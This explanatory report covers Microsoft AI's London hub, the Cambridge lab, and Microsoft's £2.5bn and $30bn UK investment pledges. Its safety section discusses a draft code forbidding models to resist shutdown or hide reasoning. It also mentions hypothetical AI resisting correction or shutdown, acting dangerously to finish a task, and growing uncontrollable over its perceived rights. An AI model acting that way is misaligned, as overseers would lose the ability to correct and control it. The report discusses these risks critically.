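Suleyman's division ran the consumer version of Copilot at the time, so the game demonstration in Copilot linked Microsoft Research with Microsoft AI. It is weak evidence of a link with the London hub, whose job was to build language models and their supporting systems. Adding the demonstration to Copilot was product work that staff in any office could have done. It was also a modest kind of transfer, because a public demonstration lets people try a model without making it part of Copilot's everyday functions.

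### Different approaches to AI safety

Microsoft AI's public position on safety starts with "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman defines as extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. In the 2025 essay, he wanted such systems to focus on particular problems and have firm limits on their autonomy. He distinguished containment (securing and controlling a system) from alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He admitted that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee either.

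Suleyman's answer was partly to build narrower systems, which should be easier to control. His main example was MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The argument is reasonable for a diagnostic tool but less reassuring for a general reasoning model such as MAI-Thinking-1, or for the AI companion that the same essay proposes for everyone. When he defined the term again in June 2026, he kept the demand for human control but left out the preference for narrow systems.

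In September 2026 the division turned the idea into a draft code of conduct for its models, which Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened to public consultation. The draft took five to six months to write, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It says a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule addresses the risk that an AI system will do something dangerous to finish a task. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that models must also not hide their reasoning.

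The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It therefore came too late to shape MAI-Thinking-1. A rule against resisting shutdown also only sets a goal for developers, who still need tests to find out whether a model obeys it. Microsoft AI's safety testing of MAI-Thinking-1 left gaps of that kind.

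Suleyman also called on the leading AI companies to coordinate. He explained to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that they should tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. Such disclosure is a smaller commitment than slowing development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised independent evaluators permanent access inside the company. Suleyman said the industry had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, agree on what the evaluators would do, set a timetable and settle the details with regulators. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

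One criticism of the humanist approach, from a discussion of the 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong titled *towards humanist superintelligence*, is that it leaves no room for the interests of AI systems. The person who shared the essay there thought it was an honest attempt to think about the future. A more critical commenter feared that Suleyman would take "humans matter more than AI" to mean that no treatment of a digital mind could ever be wrong. That doesn't follow, since people can matter more than animals without cruelty to animals being acceptable.

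In an essay published on 16 September 2026, Suleyman wrote that AIs "are not conscious" and do not suffer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *We must not sleepwalk*). He accused Anthropic of training its model Claude to expect that it might be conscious, and argued that an AI which believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control. His essay answers the criticism only for readers who share his certainty about consciousness. His warning about control is stronger because it doesn't depend on that certainty. A model could act on a belief that it has rights whether or not the belief is true. Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Microsoft, though an investor in Anthropic, wants to stop paying for its models.

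The essays and the draft code represent the views of Microsoft AI as a whole, and the London hub deserves no special credit or blame for them.

The Cambridge lab has no comparable public manifesto, and its work on safety is more technical. The Machine Intelligence team lists alignment among its subjects and aims for models that are "interpretable, and aligned with human values", but none of the papers it highlights has alignment or human oversight in its title. The closest are the studies of reasoning and memory. Tests of whether a model can really reason help people decide when to trust it, and a memory with clear sources lets them check its answers. Neither would stop a capable model from resisting shutdown, which is the problem that most concerns Suleyman.

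The lab has also studied people's control over AI in a more everyday sense, in the People-Centric AI research area. Microsoft Research still listed that area in July 2026 but had dropped it by December.

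## What did the £2.5bn pay for, and was either group part of it?

The £2.5bn was for data centres, and neither the Cambridge lab nor the London hub was part of it. Microsoft made other promises in the same announcement, and both the company and the press later mixed them up with the data-centre money.

### The terms

Microsoft set out its plans on 30 November 2023 in *Our investment in AI infrastructure, skills and security to boost the UK’s AI potential*, under three headings: capacity, capability and security. The £2.5bn appears only under capacity. Microsoft would spend it over three years on AI data centres in London and Wales, with "potential expansion into northern England". The company would bring more than 20,000 of the most advanced GPUs to the UK by 2026 and more than double its data-centre footprint there. Under the same heading, Microsoft also made a promise to university researchers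 but didn't state its cost.

Under capability, Microsoft promised to train one million people to build and work with AI. This was a separate "multi-million-pound investment", for which the company gave no exact figure. Every £10m is only £10 per trainee, so much of the training was probably online or in large groups. The plans included a professional certificate in generative AI and lessons for customers on using AI responsibly.

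The security measures had no stated sum. Microsoft said it would follow leading practice in its own AI services, add responsible-AI principles to the pledge that its 25,000 UK partners sign, and work with the government's new AI Safety Institute. These are mostly promises about how Microsoft would run its business, and they are too general for an outsider to check.

### The politics

The pledge became public a few days earlier, at Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace. Sunak counted it towards £29.5bn of new investment in the UK, three times the total from the previous summit in 2021, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to invest billions in UK AI infrastructure as foreign interest surges* (2023). The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, then visited a Microsoft building site in London. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests £2.5B in UK with a focus on artificial intelligence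 economy* (2023) quoted Hunt calling it a "massive day" for Britain's ambition to be the next Silicon Valley.

Hunt had his own reasons to welcome the £2.5bn Microsoft promised, which was £1bn more than total public spending on computing for AI. His Autumn Statement had just added £500m to that spending, bringing it to £1.5bn, as he pointed out in Health Tech World's *Microsoft invests £2.5 billion in UK AI* (2023).

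Microsoft also had reason to repair its relationship with the UK. In April 2023 the CMA had blocked its $69bn purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had publicly attacked the decision as bad for confidence in Britain. The regulator approved a revised deal in October, about seven weeks before the investment announcement. There is no public evidence that one led to the other. Microsoft was expanding its data centres in many countries at the time, and had recently promised about the same amount to Australia.

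The UK's share of that expansion was modest. Computing's *Microsoft to spend £2.5bn on AI computers in UK* compared the pledge with the $75.1bn that Microsoft had committed to new data centres worldwide over six years, and put the British share at 3%. Microsoft gave the pledge as $3.2bn, which is a little over 4% of that total. Computing had earlier estimated that the UK held about 5% of the company's data-centre infrastructure. On these rough figures, Microsoft's largest ever investment in Britain would do little more than maintain the UK's share as the company's infrastructure grew.

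### What £125,000 per GPU means

Dividing the money by the number of processors gives a simple average:

£2.5bn ÷ 20,000 GPUs = £125,000 per GPU

The £125,000 average overstates what Microsoft paid for each chip, because the £2.5bn also had to cover buildings, cooling, power supplies and the networks that connect the machines. The Cambridge lab's hardware researchers study these networks. Power alone is a large item, since 20,000 GPUs in racks like Nvidia's NVL72 would need about 33 megawatts before any cooling. Microsoft also promised "more than" 20,000 GPUs, so the average would be lower than £125,000 if it spent exactly £2.5bn.

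Microsoft pledged two and a half times as many GPUs for the UK as the 8,000 or so that Microsoft AI used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's GPUs were all at one site, while Microsoft planned to spread the UK GPUs over several sites and use them to meet demand from businesses and public bodies. The chips may also differ, because Nvidia announced the GB200, which Microsoft AI used, only in March 2024, and Microsoft has not said which models it bought for the UK.

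### Was the London hub part of it?

Microsoft announced the £2.5bn investment nearly four months before it created Microsoft AI, so it could not have planned the investment around a London hub for the division.

The confusion comes from one sentence in the April 2024 post announcing the hub, where Suleyman wrote that the hub "builds off" the £2.5bn investment. This could mean that the hub would use the new data centres or only that it was another positive announcement following the investment, but it doesn't mean that the £2.5bn paid for the hub. In the same post, Suleyman promised that Microsoft AI would make its own long-term investment in the region as it hired staff, which suggests a separate budget.

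In Microsoft's April post, Suleyman also described the £2.5bn differently, as money "to upskill the U.K. workforce for the AI era" as well as to build infrastructure. In November, training had been a separate item. The press had combined the two from the start. Business News Wales, for example, reported a £2.5bn investment in "AI infrastructure and skills". Neither of Microsoft's posts supports the press reports that presented the hub as part of the plan, though it was easy to assume that money for skills also covered a new office of AI researchers.

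The hub could still benefit from the investment if its staff use GPUs in British data centres. Microsoft has not disclosed which machines they use.

### Was the Cambridge lab part of it?

Microsoft's November post doesn't mention the lab, although it had been open for 26 years by then. Neither do the long passages of the government's press release that Health Tech World and Business News Wales reproduced. Suleyman's April 2024 post mentions the lab and the investment, but in separate sentences.

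In the November post, "Cambridge" refers to the university. Microsoft named it, along with Oxford, Imperial College, UCL, Bath and Nottingham, as a participant in Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR), a programme that gives outside researchers access to models and computing. Microsoft promised to extend AFMR to give British scientists priority access to GPUs.

AFMR is the closest connection between the announcement and the lab, because Microsoft Research, the lab's parent organisation, ran it. But the programme was for researchers outside the company. Staff at the lab may have advised or worked with some of them, though the announcement included no money or equipment for the lab.

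### How AFMR worked

Microsoft Research launched AFMR in April 2023, seven months before the £2.5bn announcement. It aimed to align AI with human goals and values, improve how people and AI interact, and speed up discovery in the natural sciences. The British extension was mainly about scientific discovery.

University researchers applied with a project, and Microsoft chose among the proposals. The autumn 2023 round shows how quickly this went:

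1. Microsoft opened the call on 24 August.
2. Researchers had until 12 September to apply.
3. Microsoft told them the results on 22 September.
4. The successful projects ran until the end of January 2024.

Each project could receive up to $20,000 in Azure credits, according to Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023). Researchers could also send requests to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and use open models such as Meta's Llama 2.

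That is useful for studying how a finished model behaves. A team can test GPT-4 for bias, for example, or use it to extract data from thousands of scientific papers. Training a new model is harder because it takes many GPUs for a long time, and $20,000 buys little of that time. At the exchange rate Microsoft used in November 2023, the maximum credit was worth about £15,600, an eighth of the £125,000 Microsoft planned to spend per GPU.

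Priority access to GPUs could therefore have helped British scientists considerably. But Microsoft did not announce how many GPUs they would get, for how long, or how it would choose which scientists got access. It is also unclear how much of the programme was new to the UK. The November post described the six universities as already participating, and Microsoft had picked the autumn projects in September.

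AFMR grew to 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, according to Microsoft's *AI for all*. If all of them had received the autumn round's maximum credit, the cost would have been:

200 × $20,000 = $4m

That is about 0.1% of the $3.2bn for British data centres, and it covers projects worldwide. Other rounds may have been larger, and the credits exclude the cost of model access, but AFMR's funding was clearly tiny compared with the construction spending.

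Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023) lists eight British universities as collaborators: the six from the announcement, plus Leeds and Loughborough. In one project, Valerio Giuffrida at Nottingham proposed foundation models for images of crops. Plant scientists use these images to measure traits such as growth or disease, but someone usually has to label each picture before a model can learn from it. Microsoft describes a plan to pre-train models on labelled and unlabelled images using self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of the data instead of human labels. Researchers could then adapt one model to many crops and tasks. The plan included computing power and data storage on Azure, so it involved more than sending questions to GPT-4.

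Microsoft has since closed AFMR. The programme's archived page, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, lists the Agentic AI Research and Innovation initiative as its successor. The new programme deals with AI agents, and the page's short description of it doesn't mention priority access to GPUs for British researchers.

### What Microsoft has delivered

The three years ended on 30 November 2026. The buildings and the training are the parts with the most public evidence.

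| Promise of November 2023 | Latest public position |
|---|---|
| £2.5bn on AI data centres over three years | No published total of the spending |
| More than 20,000 GPUs in the UK by 2026 | No published count |
| Data centres in London and Wales | Acton and Newport "nearing completion" in May 2026 |
| Possible expansion into northern England | Not part of the May 2026 update |
| One million people trained | More than one million by September 2025 |
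| Priority GPU access through AFMR | Programme closed; no published record of who got access |

Darren Hardman, Microsoft's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, wrote the May 2026 update, *Building the foundations of the UK's intelligence economy* (Hardman, 2026). It gave no opening dates for Acton, in west London, or Newport, in south Wales. Both sites were therefore still unfinished about half a year before the deadline. Microsoft could have put GPUs in its older British data centres in the meantime, so the unfinished sites don't show whether it reached 20,000 GPUs.

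The training target is the only one Microsoft has publicly reported meeting, and it did so more than a year early. In September 2025 the company said it had "helped train" more than one million people, but it didn't explain what counted, so the total could include both people who watched an hour of video and people who earned a professional certificate.

Northern England was only ever a possibility, so Microsoft has broken no promise there.

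### The $30bn plan

In September 2025, on the eve of a state visit by President Trump, Microsoft announced that it would spend much more in the UK, $30bn (about £22bn at the time) from 2025 through 2028. Half was for capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, and half was for what Microsoft called its ongoing operations in the country, including its 6,000 employees. Hardman later said the operating half also covers training.

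The Cambridge lab and the London hub are more likely to be part of the $30bn plan than of the £2.5bn. Microsoft listed "advanced research" and "AI model development", which the two groups do, among the work of its British employees, so their salaries appear to be included in the $30bn. But Microsoft would have had to pay its existing staff anyway, and neither group is known to have received a larger budget under the plan.

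Salaries can explain only part of the operating half:

$15bn ÷ 4 years ÷ 6,000 employees = $625,000 per employee per year

The rest presumably includes running costs for data centres and offices. Microsoft did not break it down or compare it with what it already spent in the UK each year, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $15bn was an increase.

Hardman argued more broadly that infrastructure such as data centres attracts research talent, citing the growing British presence of Microsoft AI's superintelligence team, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearby computing may help, but the Microsoft example is weak evidence. The London hub opened more than two years before Hardman described Acton and Newport as nearly complete, and Suleyman's stated reason for choosing London in April 2024 was the talent already there.

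### Loughton

The most prominent project in the $30bn plan was a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, planned as the country's largest. It would have more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than Microsoft had promised for the whole UK in 2023. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, would provide the site, with 50 megawatts of AI capacity, according to Data Centre Review's *Microsoft ups the stakes with $30 billion investment in the UK*. Nscale pledged £2bn to build it and expected it to create 250 permanent jobs.

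In May 2026 Hardman was still promising that Loughton would go ahead. The site was due to get electricity by the end of the year, but in July The Next Web reported that the grid could not connect it in time for the planned opening. In October The Telegraph reported that Nscale could not expect power until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out. The BBC also reported Microsoft's withdrawal.

Microsoft declined to comment. The Telegraph gave no reason for the exit (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). The lack of power is the obvious explanation, since GPUs that sit unused for several years lose much of their value. A general falling-out with Nscale is less likely, because the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and Nscale has disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44bn that run until 2033 (Ingham,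 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power, as well as other sites in the UK. It blamed a grid problem affecting the whole of London. Across the country, the demand covered by grid connection offers tripled from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts. Ofgem, the energy regulator, suspects that some of these projects are speculative. In July 2026 it proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or roughly £12m to £36m for a site of Loughton's size, which a developer would lose by leaving the queue early.

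Part of the $30bn was for Loughton, and Microsoft has not announced where that money will go instead. When it launched the plan, the company praised the government's work to reform planning and increase electricity capacity, and said this was a large part of why it could invest so much.

### How much of the money is new?

The £2.5bn and $30bn plans overlap by almost two years, so adding them together would be wrong. The first ran from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, and the second covers 2025 to 2028. If Microsoft spent the £2.5bn evenly, about £1.6bn of it fell within the second period. In its September 2025 post, Microsoft doesn't mention the earlier pledge or say whether the new total includes it.

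The buildings suggest that the £2.5bn and $30bn plans overlap. Hardman attributed Acton and Newport to the $30bn, but Microsoft named London and Wales as the locations for the £2.5bn. Microsoft (2023) published a photograph of Hunt at its new data centre in west London, which was already under construction that November. This was probably the Acton site, although Business News Wales placed the visit in north London. Either Microsoft moved the projects from one plan to the other, or it counted some of the same spending in both.

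Governments have also counted these sums. The $30bn was part of a £31bn US-UK technology deal, according to City AM's *Trump visit brings ‘historic’ £30bn investment into UK tech and AI*, and Keir Starmer, by then prime minister, called it a "generational step change". On those figures, Microsoft's operating costs made up about £11bn of the deal, more than a third. Most people would not expect a historic investment to include the wages of existing staff.

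In Microsoft's defence, it disclosed the split between capital and operating costs in its own announcement. Operating costs are still money spent in the UK, and promising four years of them is some commitment to stay. Hardman put the capital half at £11.5bn, several times the 2023 pledge. Even if that includes all £1.6bn of the possible overlap, about £9.9bn would be new.
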